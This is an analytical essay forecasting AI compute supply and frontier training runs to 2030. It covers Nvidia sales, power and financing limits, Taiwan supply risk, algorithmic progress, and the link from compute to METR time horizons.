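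If data centre products make up the same share of revenue in fiscal 2028, they will bring in about $690 billion. The equipment sold would need 17 gigawatts of power if it were all Rubin, or 4.3 gigawatts a quarter, hardly more than now. If half the revenue still came from Blackwell, the equipment would need about 22 gigawatts. Power needs would therefore grow much more slowly than revenue. The gigawatt figures are probably too low, because some customers buy less of Nvidia's equipment for each gigawatt.

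Even a constant rate means adding many large power plants' worth of capacity every year. Huang told investors that companies now have to secure land, power and buildings up to two or three years in advance. In August 2026, for example, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the rent and power payments for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to use about 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia expects the first of nine construction phases to be complete in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. That is one and a half to two and a half years after the agreement. Companies will already have chosen many of the sites for chips they expect to install in 2028, so a forecaster can check whether construction is on schedule.

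### Money

Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 63%. If their investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach $5.6 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of current US economic output.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that hyperscalers' investment was overtaking their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in. A company in that position can keep expanding by borrowing or selling shares, but it then depends on lenders and investors, who may want to see profits from AI.

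The AI developers depend on outside money even more. Kress said they were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings could support. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them and is working with six financial firms to raise over $500 billion from other investors. Its guarantees for the Ohio campus could cost it up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay.

Kress expected developers that need this kind of support to provide roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028, or about $185 billion. If Nvidia lost those sales and found no other buyers, its revenue would grow 31% that year instead of 75%. While demand exceeds supply, other customers would probably buy many of the chips. In a general loss of confidence they might not, and Nvidia would lose both sales and money on its guarantees and investments.

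### Do longer building times slow growth?

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in AI developers' computing power must slow because larger investments take longer to complete. They compared how long investments of different sizes take to go from planning to use.

| Investment by one developer | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
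| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year of lead time. Edelman and Ho argue that investors will put in a smaller amount first, see what the resulting AI product earns, and then decide on the next step, because they won't risk hundreds of billions of dollars all at once on an uncertain return. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between steps.

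Suppose an investor is willing to make each investment five times as large as the last. If each project takes one year, investment grows fivefold a year. If each takes two years, it grows 2.2-fold a year, and if each takes four, 1.5-fold, even though the investor is just as optimistic. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power and that this had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they expected longer lead times to delay it to about 2035.

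Edelman and Ho themselves raise some of the following replies. Lead times can be shorter than usual, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Better tests of AI's economic value could also let investors judge a project before it is finished.

The argument depends most on the assumption that investors wait until one data centre is finished before ordering the next. If they order during construction instead, growth can continue at the old rate despite long lead times, but they have to order further ahead and accept more risk.

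The evidence from 2026 suggests that lead times did get longer but that investors mostly didn't wait. The Ohio campus and Huang's two or three years both fit the table's range for very large projects. Yet Nvidia's year-on-year revenue growth increased from 62% in the quarter to October 2025 to 73% in the next quarter and 85% in the quarter to April 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), and was 106% and 103% in the following two. Nvidia has also committed $88 billion for supplies in fiscal 2029, long before anyone can know how much revenue the chips of 2027 will generate.

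OpenAI's plans are also closer to the original trend than to the delayed one. It has committed to or plans to buy about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, with deployments through 2030. Huang put the current cost at $60 billion per gigawatt, which implies a total of about $720 billion. However, plans on this scale can slip, and OpenAI hasn't yet built most of this capacity.

It is too early to reject the argument. Nvidia forecasts slower growth in fiscal 2028 than the 96% it expects for fiscal 2027, and it blames suppliers that can't expand fast enough. Long lead times have this effect directly, even if investors aren't cautious. The argument's hardest test will come when AI needs new chip factories, which take about twice as long to build as data centres.

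### Risks from a single supply chain

These limits would all slow growth gradually. But a forecast that extends the trend in Nvidia's past sales also depends on uninterrupted production at TSMC, which has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which has frequent earthquakes.

Epoch AI estimates that factories make a chip's processor silicon about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and package it about 8 weeks before. If a war or blockade stopped both steps in Taiwan, Nvidia could keep shipping finished packages for about two months. If only the silicon factories stopped, it could keep shipping for nearly four months. New supply would then fall close to zero, and replacing the lost factories elsewhere would take years. Data centres outside Taiwan would keep running the chips they already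 had, so the installed base would stop growing but not collapse.

Forecasters can't estimate the chance of such an interruption from past sales, because none has happened during the AI boom, so they have to add the risk separately. If the chance were 3% a year, the chance of at least one interruption over four years would be about 11%.

Export controls have a smaller effect on the world total. Nvidia's guidance already assumes no revenue from data centre processors in China. In the quarter to July, its licensed sales of H200 chips there made up less than 1% of data centre revenue. *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, lists new US export rules among the uncertainties facing Nvidia. While chips are scarce, though, Nvidia can sell most of the chips blocked from one country to buyers in another, so a new rule changes a forecast for that country much more than a forecast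 for the world. A sudden ban on a chip designed for the restricted market, such as the H20, can still cause a dip lasting a quarter or two.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after a scandal about his personal life, and Kress replaced him on an interim basis. Days later she raised the growth forecast. The chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board had no intention of bringing Huang back, but Huang had returned by the time of Estrada's Fortune article.

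Who runs Nvidia may still matter despite the higher forecast, because Kress was predicting sales of chips that the company had designed, and ordered parts for, under Huang. A new chip takes two to three years to design, so worse technical decisions would have slowed the trend from around 2029 rather than causing a sudden drop. A change of leader could have affected financing sooner, because Nvidia decides every few months which customers to support.

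### Three paths to 2030

Epoch AI guesses that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If this installed base grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach 40 million by the end of the year, an addition of 24 million. Nvidia's sales suggest a similar addition. Its data centre revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $390 billion, equivalent to 19 million H100-equivalents at the GB300's price. If Nvidia still has 64% of the market, all designers together will sell about 29 million, and several million of those won't be running by the end of 2026.

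The three paths differ in how fast yearly additions grow after that.

- **Continued:** additions grow 2.5-fold every year.
- **Slowing:** additions grow 2.4-fold in 2027, in line with Nvidia's forecast and a 35% gain in price-performance, then 2-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.5-fold as wafers and money become scarcer.
- **Interrupted:** additions grow 2.4-fold in 2027. In 2028 a stoppage in Taiwan cuts them to a tenth of the 2027 level. They recover to half of that level in 2029 and all of it in 2030.

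The table gives the installed base at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents, without deducting retired chips.

| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 40 | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,560 |
| Slowing | 40 | 98 | 213 | 409 | 702 |
| Interrupted | 40 | 98 | 103 | 132 | 190 |

The paths are almost identical in 2027, when existing orders determine most of the supply, but by 2030 the highest total is eight times the lowest. If every chip from before 2026 had worn out by 2030, the interrupted path's total would fall from 190 million to about 174 million, while the other two totals would barely change.

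On the continued path, with price-performance improving by 35% a year, spending on chips would have to grow about 1.85-fold a year, or 12-fold by 2030. If Nvidia kept its market share, its data centre revenue would reach about $4.6 trillion that year. At $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt, its chips alone would need 115 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030, roughly a quarter of average US electricity use. Later chip generations may bring in more revenue per gigawatt, which would reduce the power needed but not the cost.

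On the slowing path, Nvidia's data centre revenue would be about $1.4 trillion in 2030, and its chips would need about 36 gigawatts of new capacity that year. This path requires spending to grow less than fourfold in four years. It seems the best central estimate unless AI starts to earn enough to justify several trillion dollars of investment a year.

A loss of investor confidence could cause a milder interruption than a stoppage in Taiwan. If additions fell by half in 2028, then doubled in each of the next two years, the total would reach about 300 million by the end of 2030.

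The gaps look smaller when measured in time. The slowing path reaches 702 million at the end of the decade, less than a year after the continued path passes that level in early 2030. The interrupted path is then about two years and four months behind the continued path.

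## From total supply to the largest training run

The world could have 700 million H100-equivalents in 2030 without anyone training a model on more than a few million of them. Total supply limits the size of a training run, but developers choose how much of their own computing power to put into one model, and so far they have stayed well below that limit.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. Yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released that summer, took less training compute than February's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large amount of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the result disappointing. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. Extra compute brought larger gains there,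 but OpenAI couldn't scale post-training quickly enough to match GPT-4.5's total compute.

The developer with the most chips didn't do the largest known training runs either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seven times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, which came out in the same month. At the end of that year, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had about a third of OpenAI's computing power.

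### Chips, speed and time

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak FLOP/s, their utilisation and the length of the run, so its growth rate is the product of the growth rates of these four factors. Epoch AI estimated three of those rates for the largest models since 2018. The last column splits the total growth using logarithms, because the rates multiply.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth |
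|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

Together, these rates imply growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly. Most of the gap comes from missing data, since developers often disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse. Utilisation may have contributed another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

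According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. FLOP per dollar must therefore have improved by a factor of about 1.43 a year, close to the measured improvement in chips' price-performance. If runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, developers' spending per day of training grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The yearly growth factor of 5 is then roughly 2.5 × 1.4 × 1.43, and more than half of the growth comes from larger and more expensive clusters.

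Longer runs can't contribute for much longer. Epoch AI calculates that it rarely makes sense to train for more than about nine months. The reasoning starts from a developer who wants to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but the developer has to use older methods and chips. If methods improve 3 times a year and price-performance 1.35 times, the same daily budget buys 4.05 times as much effective compute for each year the developer waits. A run of T years then produces effective compute in proportion to

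T × 4.05^(−T)

which is highest when T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or 8.6 months.

Effective compute falls only slightly if a run is a few months longer or shorter than the best length. A 12-month run would produce 6% less effective compute than the best run while using 40% more chip time. A six-month run would also produce about 6% less but would use 30% less chip time, so developers who care about cost have a reason to stop well short of nine months. The formula assumes that developers can't change methods or chips during a run, but Epoch AI thinks they can add new chips with some engineering effort.

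On the current trend, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing made up for the lost growth in run length, training compute would then grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

### The largest known runs

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 each year. Over five years, that would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the low end and about 7,800 at the high end. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so the trend is better supported for the years up to then than for the past 18 months.

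Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is still the largest for which Epoch AI lists an estimate. Larger runs have almost certainly followed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, came out more than a year after Grok 4, and both companies have far more chips than xAI had then. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since mid-2025, it will be about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. Large runs have also become more common. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

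Outsiders have to estimate these figures because the leading developers rarely publish them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes several methods, which need different information.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a fully public run on computing power donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and it is training on 18 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the full run takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Open Athena calls it the largest open and live training run in history, but Grok 4 took about 200 times as much compute.

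A training run's compute can be estimated from its hardware and training time. OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. If the chips ran at 30% of their 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, the run took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large runs usually achieve 30% to 50% of peak, so not knowing the exact figure adds only a modest error, much less than not knowing how many chips a developer used or for how long.

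When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose scores and training compute it knows. It checked this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to work through a problem before answering.

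A forecaster shouldn't use these score-based estimates to study how ability depends on compute, because Epoch AI derived the compute from the ability.

Sometimes the only clue to a training run's size is a comment about its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

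In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It labelled only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The trend in frontier training compute therefore depends heavily on rough estimates for these leading companies.

Epoch AI's database sorts estimates into three grades by their 90% error range. At 5-fold annual growth, each range corresponds to a length of time.

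| Grade | Error range | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 26 months |

A forecast based on a trend across many models is less sensitive to errors for individual models than one that starts from a single record-holder, because the errors partly cancel out across the trend.

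### What a run costs

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. That is about $2 per H100-hour, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Performing the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many H100-hours would require 57% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which is above the usual range. Either one of the estimates is somewhat off or xAI used lower-precision numbers for part of the training.

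For models whose cost nobody has reported, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a run's training compute by the computation each chip actually does per hour gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the hourly price gives the cost. A run the size of Grok 4 on H100s would cost $420 million at 50% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, but $1.4 billion at 30% and $3. So outsiders who know the training compute exactly may still know the cost only to within a factor of three.

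Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4 times a year, which now looks too low. With training compute growing 5 times a year, that rate would require FLOP per dollar to double every year, much faster than chips have improved. The newer figure of 3.5 times a year fits better. Grok 4 cost $490 million to train in 2025. Starting from there, training a single model would cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $39 billion in 2030 at the older rate, or $6 billion and $257 billion at the newer one.

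These estimates spread the cost of a cluster over its useful life and count only the share for the time spent training the model. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes about half of the spending to GPUs and the rest to other hardware and energy. A developer that buys a new cluster has to raise the full price in advance, which is several times more than the estimated training cost.

### Where the rest of the computing power goes

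In May 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI found that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in September. The last column compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world |
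|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. That total is uncertain too. If the delay between sale and first use were six months instead of three, only about 12 million would have been operating, and the five would have had just over half.

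OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses chip specifications to estimate how many chips that capacity could run. It got a similar result by dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the likely rental price of the chips. These figures exclude the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, which might add about 25%.

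Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their AI laboratories get only part of it. Google assigns about half of its capacity to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Outside Google and Meta, smaller developers train their own models, and other companies run models whose weights anyone can download. Chips are also used in biology, robotics and video.

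Even a leading laboratory uses most of its chips for work other than training its next model. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). R&D includes running small experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the R&D spending went to the final training runs of released models.

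| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. But MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

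Final training runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the 9.6% of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would correspond to about 17% of its FLOP.

These shares give another estimate for late 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year. If half of that goes to R&D and a tenth of the R&D spending goes to final training runs, OpenAI will spend $2.5 billion on them. At Grok 4's 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for all of the final runs together, less than half of what the 5-fold trend gives for the largest run alone. Newer chips would raise the estimate, but rental prices rose about 30% early this year. The largest run so far is probably between 10²⁷ and 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP,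 and growth may already have fallen below 5 times a year.

### The largest data centres

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, which is easiest when they are at one site. The size of the largest data centre is therefore useful evidence about the largest possible training run. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year.

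| Date | Record-holder | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |

If the largest site grows 3.3 times a year and training runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the compute available for a single run grows 4.6 times a year, close to the trend in training compute. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the total used to train Grok 4. In practice, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

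Known construction plans point to slower growth than the seven-month trend. The trend reaches about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when the largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. Companies may still announce expansions that would open by then, but a site of that size takes about two years to build.

Developers can also combine sites, so the largest data centre isn't a strict limit for a company that has several. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The size of the largest data centre matters more in China, where Huawei's data centre in Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*), roughly the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

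### When training outgrows supply

The largest training run can't keep growing fivefold a year while the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold. At those rates, the largest run's share of supply doubles every year. If it starts at one sixty-fourth of the world's chips, the largest run six years later would need all of them.

The actual share was close to that in 2025. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would occupy 114,000 H100s for 90 days. About 9 million H100-equivalents were operating in mid-2025, so the run would have used about 1.2% of them. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in late 2031.

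Growth would have to slow long before then, because no developer has all the world's chips or can stop serving its users to train a model. If one developer could get 20% of world supply, about twice OpenAI's share, and put half of it into a single run, the limit would be 10% of supply, which the trend reaches in mid-2028. Stretching the run from 90 days to nine months would delay that until early 2030.

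For now, the leading developers can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It got some of its new capacity by agreeing to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a rival for up to $15 billion a year. Lenders have also been willing to finance expansion. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centre plans, and investors arranged much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026.

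Developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's total for only a limited time. If two developers together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples, they would have about 80% within five years. If the total grows by a factor of only 2.5 each year, they would reach 80% in three. Long-term contracts for many of the remaining chips would probably slow them down sooner.

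After that, either supply has to grow faster or training has to grow more slowly. By You's calculation, keeping developers' computing power growing 4 times a year would then require AI investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. Investment that doubled every year from about $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030. He thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Slower growth in compute wouldn't stop progress, since developers would still get better chips every year and could train new models with the computing power they had.

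The next table applies both shares to the three supply paths for the end of 2030. It gives the size in FLOP of a 90-day training run that uses 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| Share of world supply | Interrupted (190 million) | Slowing (702 million) | Continued (1,560 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, as for Grok 4 | 7 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 5.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 10% | 5.8 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.8 × 10²⁹ |

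The size of the largest training run depends as much on one developer's share of the chips as on the total supply. A developer with 10% of the chips after a stoppage in Taiwan could train as large a model as one with 1.2% on the continued path. Training for nine months would triple every figure, and using 8-bit numbers throughout could double them.

If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2030, seven times the highest figure in the table. On the slowing path, a 10% share implies average growth of about 3 times a year from mid-2025, or 3.7 times if the run lasts nine months. A rate in that range is a better basis for a forecast to 2030 than the historical rate of 5 times a year.

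## From computing power to AI capability

To forecast AI ability from projected training compute, a forecaster adjusts the compute figure for improvements in methods and then relates the result to some measured ability.

### Effective compute

The adjusted figure, effective compute, is a product:

effective compute = C × A

Effective compute is A × C, where C is the training compute and A is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability since a base year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms made it 700 times quicker to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, between 2019 and 2026. By that estimate, A is 700 with 2019 as the base year, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

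Researchers can't observe A directly, so they usually fit a curve relating loss to compute and date, using data on many models. They then credit better methods with any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied this approach to hundreds of models and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 3 times a year. Most forecasts use a rate close to that.

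Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold rate covers only pretraining, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of 10-fold a year that also covers post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate from newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and its results span a very wide range. Recent estimates of A also depend on uncertain values of C. Over five years, a 3-fold yearly improvement in methods multiplies effective compute by about 240, and a 10-fold yearly improvement multiplies it by 100,000.

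### Selection bias

Developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can distort the fitted curve. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that the error can go either way. If the companies with the best methods also collect the most data, gains from the methods look like gains from the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If companies with good methods use less data because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high.

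Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the usual way of estimating it gave 16.5% if companies with better methods tended to use more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% if they tended to use less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much companies' methods differ.

Experiments that hold the methods fixed suggest that the 2024 study's estimate is too high. In those experiments, the exponent that describes how fast more data reduces loss is about 0.37, but the study got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill roughly calculates that the study overstated the rate ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn 3 times a year into about 13% a year. That seems too low, because direct tests of individual methods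 have found larger gains. Whitfill also notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

### Gains that need large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one innovation at a time. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations cut it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for other innovations still left the total gain below 100-fold.

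Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of language network, to Transformers. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolated the two curves to the compute of 2023 and got a 352-fold saving from early Transformers alone. A better balance between model size and amount of data added a factor of 3.7. All the gains they could explain multiply to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year, and these two changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

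The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three innovations that work at any model size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on a model of 165 million parameters, while the Transformer's gain at large scale was 10 to 50 times or more.

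If this is right, a forecaster can't assume that either training compute or algorithmic progress will slow while the other continues at its old rate. If training compute stopped growing, methods that kept improving threefold a year would take more than six years to deliver a thousandfold gain. The upper limit for small models, a 100-fold gain over 11 years, works out to about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take more than 16 years.

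### Measuring ability as a time horizon

Forecasters still have to convert effective compute into a measure of ability. Many now use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to an AI. It then fits a curve relating the AI's success rate to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI would succeed half the time.

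METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI works for two hours, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean the AI can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and were done by people with little background knowledge of the project.

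METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Training compute also grew exponentially over that period, so the two trends may be connected.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a connection between computing power and AI capability. Growth rates below are logarithmic, so when two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add.

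1. **Time horizon depends on effective compute.** If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then horizon growth = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of A).
2. **Algorithmic progress depends on experiments.** The model assumes that A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. The λ describes how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means that improvements get harder to find. A can then grow at a steady rate only if E keeps growing, and its growth settles at λ/β times the growth of E.
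3. **Training and experiments grow together.** If a developer splits its research compute between them in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total. Horizon growth is then γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth.

If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. Fourfold growth in compute would then give 3.4-fold growth in the horizon, or a doubling every 6.8 months, close to METR's original trend.

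The derivation requires γ to be constant, which Whitfill and colleagues tested on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. If γ is constant, a graph of time horizon against compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for both families. A fit with a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of data. After an adjustment for this, the fit explained 94.9%.

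This is decent support over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. Most of these time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and METR took less care than usual in its direct measurements of the Llama models.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the result to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With this slowdown, an AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at the old rate. If the AI had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Delays are larger for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress they require would come after the slowdown begins.

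Allowing for growth in research staff made little difference, as halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% before. In a second check, which allowed the line to keep flattening, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose the horizon grows at the same rate as compute, as it roughly has at OpenAI. If compute growth then slows to 2-fold a year, the horizon doubles only every 12 months. The table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The last row uses METR's faster recent trend.

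| Assumption | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth falls to 2-fold | 12 months | 2.0 times | 3.4 years |
| Original trend continues | 7 months | 3.3 times | 2.0 years |
| Trend since 2023 continues | 129 days | 7.1 times | 1.2 years |

The previous section suggested that training compute would grow 3 to 3.7 times a year through 2030, instead of 5. If growth in all of a developer's research compute slowed in the same proportion, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to between nine and ten months.

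### Faster horizons, slower growth in chip sales

Growth in time horizons has sped up. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that they doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period but every 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the latest estimate for the period since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158.

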